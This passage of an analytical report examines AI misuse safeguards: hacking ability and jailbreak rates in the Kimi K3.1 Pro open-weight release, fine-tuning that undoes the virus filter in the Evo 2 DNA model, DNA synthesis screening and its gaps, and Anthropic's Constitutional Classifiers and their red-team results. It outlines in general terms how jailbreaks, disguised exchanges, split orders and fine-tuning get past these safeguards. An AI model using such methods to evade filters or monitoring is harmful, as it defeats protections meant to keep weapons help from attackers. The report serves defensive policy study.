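| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% | 54% | 1.8 |

Without Moonshot's filtering, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. By the rough conversion, an attacker needs about 28% more attempts with the released model than with the unfiltered build, but only about a third as many as with K3.

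Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. The smallest test that could produce all three percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 17 and 19. The test may have been larger, but if it had only 21 tasks, the model would have solved two fewer without the data, which could easily be chance.

### Why the hacking ability survived

Writing an exploit involves a lot of ordinary programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why it crashed, change something and try again, sometimes for hours. Moonshot kept the tasks that teach these skills because its paying customers want those skills. Casper and colleagues had predicted this difficulty when they doubted that filtering could separate attack from defence in computer security.

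OpenAI's experiment helps explain the result. gpt-oss had failed at hacking mostly because it was a poor agent, and extra practice at hacking did little to change that. Moonshot made its model a better agent in general, and the model's exploit score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% even without the security material. The two results suggest that hacking ability in these models depended more on general competence than on specialised training data.

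Moonshot's method was also less thorough than filtering from the start. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it inherits whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training. A model trained from scratch without that material might have scored lower, though a strict enough filter would also remove what the model needs to write secure code.

An attacker who has the weights can also restore the missing security data by fine-tuning the model on it. Moonshot's unfiltered build gives an idea of the result. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the worst version it could produce. By that standard, the relevant score for K3.1 Pro is at least 90.5%, because an attacker could focus training on exploits more than Moonshot did.

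### What outsiders have measured since

Moonshot promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes additional memory, and fine-tuning it takes considerably more.

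No outside group appears to have published a fine-tuning attack on the model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

In December 2026, AISI published an independent measurement of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June as a hosted model. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for three simulated networks:

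| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic security; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 runs completed | 2 of 10 |
| The same kind of company with tighter security; the model starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few runs, a difference of one run is not meaningful, so the table supports no claim stronger than "comparable". Real networks should also be harder to attack, because nobody was defending the simulated ones, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and AISI had planted a route through the first two.

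AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but did not have to alter Kimi, which refused none of the tasks. The contrast with the 0.3% figure may be due to the form of the request, because an agent working through a simulated network can look much like a legitimate security tester.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42 in API fees. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds in three runs out of ten pays about $140 per success. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* defends open weights by arguing that the danger of an open model as capable as Mythos depends on the agent software and computing needed to run it as well as on the weights. These prices weaken that defence, because attackers can rent the model by the run instead of owning 35 suitable GPUs, which few people do. A hosting company could still watch for misuse, but a group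 running the model on its own machines would avoid that monitoring.

AISI's test doesn't confirm Moonshot's 81.0%, because it did not cover exploit development. It also used Moonshot's API rather than a downloaded copy. Only a test of the downloaded weights could settle whether the published version is much weaker than the one Moonshot had shown, as the commenter expected. But Moonshot announced the data removal when it launched the API, and AISI treats the hosted and published versions as the same model.

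### Which models to compare a release with

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Its standard was that K3.1 Pro should remain behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with this standard, since Kimi arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5.

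OpenAI had also tested whether gpt-oss was much more capable than the open-weight models people could already download. K3.1 Pro would probably have failed that test. Its exploit score was more than twice that of K3, which had outperformed GLM-5.2, another leading open-weight model, in the July government tests. The same release can therefore add little compared with hosted models and a great deal compared with open ones.

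Comparing an open release with hosted models treats abilities behind safeguards as if they were freely available. If an open model exactly matches a hosted one, the release adds nothing on a capability test. But with the invented figures used in the earlier cost formulas, a success costs $2,600 on the hosted model, while a use of the open model with its safeguards removed costs $70, or $140 per success if half the uses work. The example shows that a release can make an ability much cheaper without raising the maximum capability available. OpenAI's comparison with a version of o3 that never refused has the same weakness, because it is fair only if the real o3 is easy to jailbreak.

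Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail, so without a new open release, an attacker could still get capabilities somewhere between those of the best existing open model and the best hosted one. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes openly available models as already extremely useful for several offensive tasks. If that is right, withholding any single model achieves less. This argument is stronger for routine attacks than for attacks at the level K3.1 Pro reached, which AISI had not previously seen in an open-weight model.

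### How small steps add up

Comparing only with other open models runs into the problem that Bengio and colleagues warned of, that acceptable additions accumulate. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a new model may score at most five points above the best open model on some test of dangerous ability. If that model scores *C*₀, then after *n* releases the best score can be as high as

*C*₀ + 5*n*

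Twelve releases can raise it from 20% to 80%, and each developer can correctly report a small marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues recognise this in their paper and recommend looking at absolute risk too.

Moonshot's standard has no upper limit either. If open models always stay a few months behind hosted ones, their abilities rise as fast as the hosted frontier does. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In December, it found that the lag had broadly held while the ability available to everyone had risen considerably. In every run they completed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network that Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed to breach. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's hosted frontier during 2027, and a model that did so could still satisfy Moonshot's standard.

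The delay has some value if defenders use it, and Moonshot argues that open weights help them do so. Organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review, without sending the code to anyone else. This is a real benefit, but it depends on defenders repairing flaws as fast as attackers exploit them. Neither of Moonshot's measurements covers whether they do.

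Other proposals add an absolute limit. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how the company assessed its Inkling models, says that showing a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is important but insufficient. The company wants to widen access in stages, using what it learns at each stage to decide on the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommend tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A tier sets a limit only if someone decides in advance which scores belong in it, and OpenAI's High threshold is one attempt to do that. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach that threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

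A ceiling can also be too strict, because withholding a model means losing its benefits. The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It still argues that open weights may reduce the larger danger of losing control of far more powerful AI, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The estimate is one person's judgement, but the essay compares expected harm and benefit on the same scale, which neither OpenAI nor Moonshot attempted for its release.

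## Biological design models, which cannot refuse

Language models such as gpt-oss and Kimi take requests in words. A biological design model takes a string of letters that represents DNA or a protein and returns more letters or a score. The letters don't show what the user wants the result for, so developers can't use refusal training to block harmful requests. To prevent misuse, they can instead filter the training data, limit who gets the weights, or rely on checks at the companies that make the physical DNA.

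### How Evo 2 works

The best-studied case is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and several partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two main versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Evo 2 treats each of DNA's four letters as a token, and its developers trained it to predict the next letter, much as language models are pre-trained. The larger version trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all branches of life, which took an estimated 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

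A biologist can judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the original and altered sequences. Evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, so a large drop in probability suggests the mutation does damage. The model can also write new DNA by continuing a sequence. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed by experiment.

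Chan and colleagues argue that refusal training assumes a model represents intent and can decline a request. A vaccine researcher and an attacker studying the same virus could enter the same sequence into a biological design model. A developer can put in front of the model a chatbot that can refuse requests, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the chatbot. The chatbot's refusals may also be a poor guide to danger. In SPIKE-Bench, a test that Chan and colleagues cite, language models' refusals poorly predicted how risky their protein sequences were.

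### What the developers left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages. They then tested the effect in three ways, the first of which uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(correct next letter))

A model that always predicts the right letter has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives each of the four letters a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of their effects. When the team tried to get the model to generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

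They then published the weights, the code and the training data. They warn in their paper that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure", and two other groups soon tested whether it would.

### What fine-tuning recovered

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used four high-end GPUs to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 public genomes of harmful human viruses. They kept 12 more genomes for testing. Any further training might change the scores, so they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages as a control.

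They also tested whether each copy could tell which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, using a virus absent from both the original training and the fine-tuning. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 genomes | Perplexity on the 12 unseen genomes | Escape test |
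|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.84 | 3.83 | No better than guessing |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 | No better than guessing |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The large drop to 2.16 was on genomes the model had just trained on, and may largely reflect memorisation. On unseen genomes, the change from 3.83 to 3.55 means the probability of the correct letter rose from about 26% to 28%. The difference from the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant. The escape score of 0.59 is better evidence that the model learned something general, though a tool built for that task scored 0.8.

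Black and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could recover. To save computing, they cut the length of DNA the model could consider at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model. They also tested only prediction, not whether the fine-tuned model could write a working viral genome.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured the cost more closely in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, again with the 7-billion-parameter version. The dollar figures below assume that renting a GPU costs $4 an hour. The correlations measure how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

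| Method | GPU-hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps of fine-tuning on close relatives of a missing species | 0.72 | $3 | Perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of harmless DNA from the original training data |
| 2,000 steps on a broad set of human viruses | 28.9 | $116 | Correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |
| No fine-tuning, only a simple probe of the model's activations | Not reported | – | Correlation of 0.159 |

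The last result suggests that some of the unwanted ability was already in the published weights. But not all of the probe's score came from Evo 2. The probe learned from 5,600 laboratory measurements, and the same kind of probe on a Llama language model, which was not trained on DNA, did about two-thirds as well. The gap was larger for a probe that predicted how lethal different strains of one virus are, where Evo 2 scored 77% higher than Llama.

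Fine-tuning also worked less well when the training viruses were less closely related to the missing ones. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on a missing genus by about 20%, but it remained above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker therefore needs data fairly close to the virus of interest, which is rarely hard to find for a known virus.

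A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in rank. Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are too limited to exploit readily. ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses, did only about as well on the same test. The filter was easy to undo, but unfiltered models of this generation had little of this ability to begin with. The result would be more worrying for a model that could predict the effects of mutations well.

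Protein models show a similar weakness. The developers of ESM3 removed viral sequences and listed toxins from the training data of its open version. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which ESM3 still rebuilt known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large share of attempts. Some of these researchers have also helped develop weight locking, which changes how a DNA model's weights are written so that ordinary fine-tuning recovers less of the missing ability. An attacker who knew about the lock could rewrite the weights and recover some of that ability, much as Rosati and colleagues did with a filtered language model.

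### Why filtering is weaker here than in language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, the main obstacle for an attacker was the expense of assembling good expert text. The material missing from Evo 2 is genomes that laboratories have already sequenced, labelled and put in public databases. The US repository that Wei and colleagues used supplied more than 10 million distinct sequences of viruses from human hosts, and Black and colleagues needed only 110 genomes for a measurable effect. The one-off cost *R* in the formula for open-weight models is therefore little more than a few hours of GPU time and the skill to use it.

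The skill needed to fine-tune a model may not remain an obstacle for long. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, which coding agents can increasingly supply. It concludes that filtering training data slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data are public and the weights are open.

Filtering is easier for genomes than for English text because every genome in a curated database is labeled with its species. A developer can remove a whole group without guessing which documents are dangerous. The Evo 2 filter was probably about as clean as a filter can be, so its poor resistance to fine-tuning is stronger evidence of filtering's limits.

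The missing data are also valuable to honest researchers. Black and colleagues point out that weakening a model on viruses may slow the design of vaccines, especially in an epidemic. A vaccine laboratory could fine-tune Evo 2 on viral genomes and publish the resulting model so that others can check its work, but everyone would then have access to a version with the filter undone.

### Tiered access to models and data

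If filtering a published model achieves so little, a developer can withhold the most capable version. Chan and colleagues describe a range of options, from open weights, through access for vetted researchers, to API-only access. They consider controlling access the most important safeguard for biological models, because a developer can monitor use, check outputs and withdraw access only while it still runs the model.

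A few developers have restricted access to their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind allows only selected researchers to use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Brixi and colleagues list the largest ESM3 model, with 98 billion parameters, as closed, although its developers published a smaller, filtered one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The study assessed 57 tools in detail, so these percentages correspond to 13 tools, eight of them fully open source. The sample is small, but the study found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to get,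 so developers do not seem to have been restricting the more dangerous ones.

Another option is to restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, which would sort pathogen data by how much they could help someone build a dangerous model. Even a low level would involve logs and limits on automated downloads. At the highest levels, vetted researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing service that holds the data, monitors their use and can check results before they leave. The paper also proposes government funding for these services, because otherwise the restrictions would mostly burden scientists who cannot afford an alternative.

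Data levels cannot make public genomes private again, just as a developer cannot take back published weights. They would matter more for data from future experiments, particularly those that measure how mutations change what a virus does. A genome alone does not include these measurements, and a model trained on them could probably learn much faster.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, has recommended combining tiered access with checks on each design. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that does this. The software screens requests and outputs, attaches a signed record to each design, and grants access based on the design's risk and the user's verified standing. No user, however well verified, can access a design in the most dangerous category. The software also checks for dangerous designs split across several requests. However, no real authority backs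 its credentials, although it has an interface for connecting one, and its developers acknowledge that new ways of disguising a design could get past it. Like any external filter, it does not constrain someone who runs a private copy of a model.

### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer must be physically made before it can infect anyone. Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA order it from a synthesis company. In synthesis screening, the company compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. If either check raises a doubt, staff investigate before they ship anything.

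Screening of synthetic DNA orders takes place outside both the model and the server that hosts it, so it works the same way whether the design came from a hosted model, a stripped open-weight model or a textbook. In the cost formula for open-weight models, screening adds a cost to each use that requires synthetic DNA, and sharing a stripped model does not reduce that added cost. Screening also creates a risk of arrest, because the customer has to give a name and a delivery address.

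The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding. The framework initially had suppliers check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

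NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
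- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

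The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, while the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the draft before it can become law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) compares these efforts with those of the US and New Zealand. She expects American rules to spread screening abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers.

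### Who can still avoid screening

The largest gap in the US policy is that it applies only to buyers with federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Many suppliers will probably screen all their orders, since handling the two groups separately is awkward, but NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address the gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one law that covers every supplier. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening.

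Cost does not seem to be a strong objection. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK estimate of £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, but large US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, partly because they compete with firms that skip the checks.

Other weaknesses would remain even if every supplier had to screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information to recognise related orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back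 or replace these machines but does not require them to. She also points out that scientists can modify existing DNA without ordering a new sequence.

Much screening software looks for similarity to known hazards, so it can miss a protein that an AI design tool has given a rather different sequence but the same function. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which screening software failed to detect such variants reliably. The researchers told the software's developers, whose revised versions did much better, but the researchers expect design tools to improve too. Software that predicts what a sequence does would be a more lasting solution than expanding the list of known hazards. NIST will test screeners and suppliers under the new policy, but its duties depend on funding that Congress has not yet guaranteed.

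The 2030 targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 28% of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers those are. An attacker who guesses wrong may have the order reported to the FBI. Someone who fine-tunes Evo 2 on a private machine does not run that risk.

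## Constitutional Classifiers, filters around a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can screen every prompt and answer because they pass through its servers, much as a DNA supplier can screen the orders customers send in. Anthropic does this with filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They are separate from refusal training and can block an answer after a jailbreak has got past the model's refusals.

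### How the 2025 version works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds the filters:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.
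2. A language model without refusal training writes requests of every kind on both lists, together with answers.
3. Anthropic multiplies these synthetic examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them as known jailbreaks. A language model also devises new jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless material and fine-tunes two language models on the collection, one to check prompts and one to check answers.

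When a new threat appears, staff can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the filters. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because without it the filters would block too many harmless requests.

The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the answer, so users can watch the answer appear instead of waiting for a check of the finished text. Its training minimises

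loss = λ · (error in predicting the next token) + Σ error(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The error is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. Because the sum covers every token, the classifier does better the earlier it recognises a harmful answer. The λ term steadies the training.

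The system stops the answer at the first token whose score passes a threshold, so one high score is enough. To match this, training gradually switches from using each token's own score to using the highest score so far.

### What the red team found

Anthropic recruited people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

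An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained at least half as much detail as the unguarded model's answers on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer.

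Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They treat the best participant's result as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all *N* steps is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. A real attacker could try again or find some answers elsewhere, so the calculation probably overstates the protection.

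The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version focused on blocking chemical weapons content and tested it with automated jailbreaks. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

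The 2025 evidence thus came from two systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the version practical for customers had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. The bounty was probably a further challenge with $55,000 in prizes, in which one entrant succeeded.

### The 2026 version

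*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a more usable form of the same design, with separate filters for prompts and answers. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average.

Part of the problem was that the output classifier checked the answer without the question, and an answer can look harmless on its own. But disguising an exchange also made the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. The difference suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

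Anthropic replaced the input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50% more computing. To save computing, Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front, which checks all traffic and passes on about 10% of it for a more careful check. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers the larger one.

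The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the set of activations from every layer at token *t*, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

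Training such a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If only the later part of a conversation is harmful, an ordinary loss would train the probe to flag the harmless opening too. Anthropic's loss therefore weights each position in proportion to *e* raised to the probe's score there, before σ converts it. If the score is −3 at a point in the opening and +2 at a point in the harmful part, the first point gets 0.7% of their combined weight. The training also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger a flag.

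In deployment, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak here has to get answers to all eight.

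| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% | 27.8 |
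| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. According to Anthropic, the design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal figure comes from running the filter on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025.

The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest design's rate of 13 flaws in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests. Outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, with considerable effort.

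Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 tests, they fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. By either comparison, the filter will very rarely refuse an ordinary user's request.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of many companies' models and times how long its experts take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the time needed had risen sharply for some. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also compares kinds of request, and The Decoder gives AISI's figure for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that AISI tested in spring 2026.

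| What AISI tested | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, a leading system | 10 minutes, with a publicly known flaw |
| Biological misuse, a leading system released six months later | More than 7 hours, with a new method |
| Comparison of request types: biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Comparison of request types: other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| Computer attacks, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |

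The first two rows differ by a factor of about 40. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gains to the effort a company puts into its defences. Among the models it compared, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so developers cannot expect more capable models to resist attack by default. The last row suggests that at least one company had begun to defend against computer attacks about as well as others had defended against biological misuse, though the comparison is loose because the systems and requests differed. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

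*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for less than $300 each, and for $24 in Grok's weakest subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though that figure depends on the attacks it tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

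Hours and dollars are better measures than success rates because a success rate, like TAR's average, depends on how many weak attacks the tester counts. In Sharma and colleagues' data, even a model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to only about 16% of a sample of the red team's prompts, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. These figures help compare the layers, but they are a poor measure of how hard the system would be to break.

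An attacker also needs only one method that works. A filter may stop 99.9% of attempts until somebody finds that method, and then stop almost none of the attempts that use it. The attacker's cost is therefore the time spent searching. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $1,400 and a ten-minute search costs $33.

Expert hours are also an imperfect measure, because each figure comes from one team's attack on one system and automation can make old figures obsolete. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, and warns that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

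### What the provider can do in reply

Participants in Anthropic's programme could keep trying after the filter blocked them. On the public service, an attacker's failed attempts leave a record, and the provider can ban the account. If it banned an account after every 100 attempts (an invented figure), the 198,000 attempts on the final design would have used up 1,980 accounts.

The provider can also repair the filter by turning a logged attack into training examples, retraining the classifier and installing the new version for every customer at once. Anthropic has used exchanges from some of its red-teamers in training. A repair that blocks a universal jailbreak early keeps its cost per use high. The $1,400 method costs $70 per use if the provider blocks it after 20 uses, but only 14 cents per use if it works 10,000 times.

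A retrained filter may block the reported attack but miss a similar one. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI broke those on GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The provider also has to learn of the attack first. AI Frontiers considers the present system for disclosing jailbreaks broken, and reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their operations.

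### Harmless parts, false alarms and fine-tuning

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project whose parts all look innocent. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers tried splitting harmful tasks into such parts, and none found a universal jailbreak for the prototype. But they were working on ten preset questions, whereas a real project might consist largely of questions that any chemistry student could ask. Blocking all of those would make the model useless for chemistry. Account monitoring is better suited to the problem, although it too will miss work spread over several accounts or companies' models.

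False alarms mostly affect people in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The overall refusal rate can be low even when these users are refused often. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their requests were refused. Computer security is probably even harder, because so much legitimate work resembles an attack. AISI notes that misuse may be easier to block when fewer harmless requests resemble it.

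The remaining difficulty is customer fine-tuning, which has weakened refusals in hosted GPT and Gemini models even when the training data were harmless. The UK AI Security Institute warns that fine-tuning APIs may create weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

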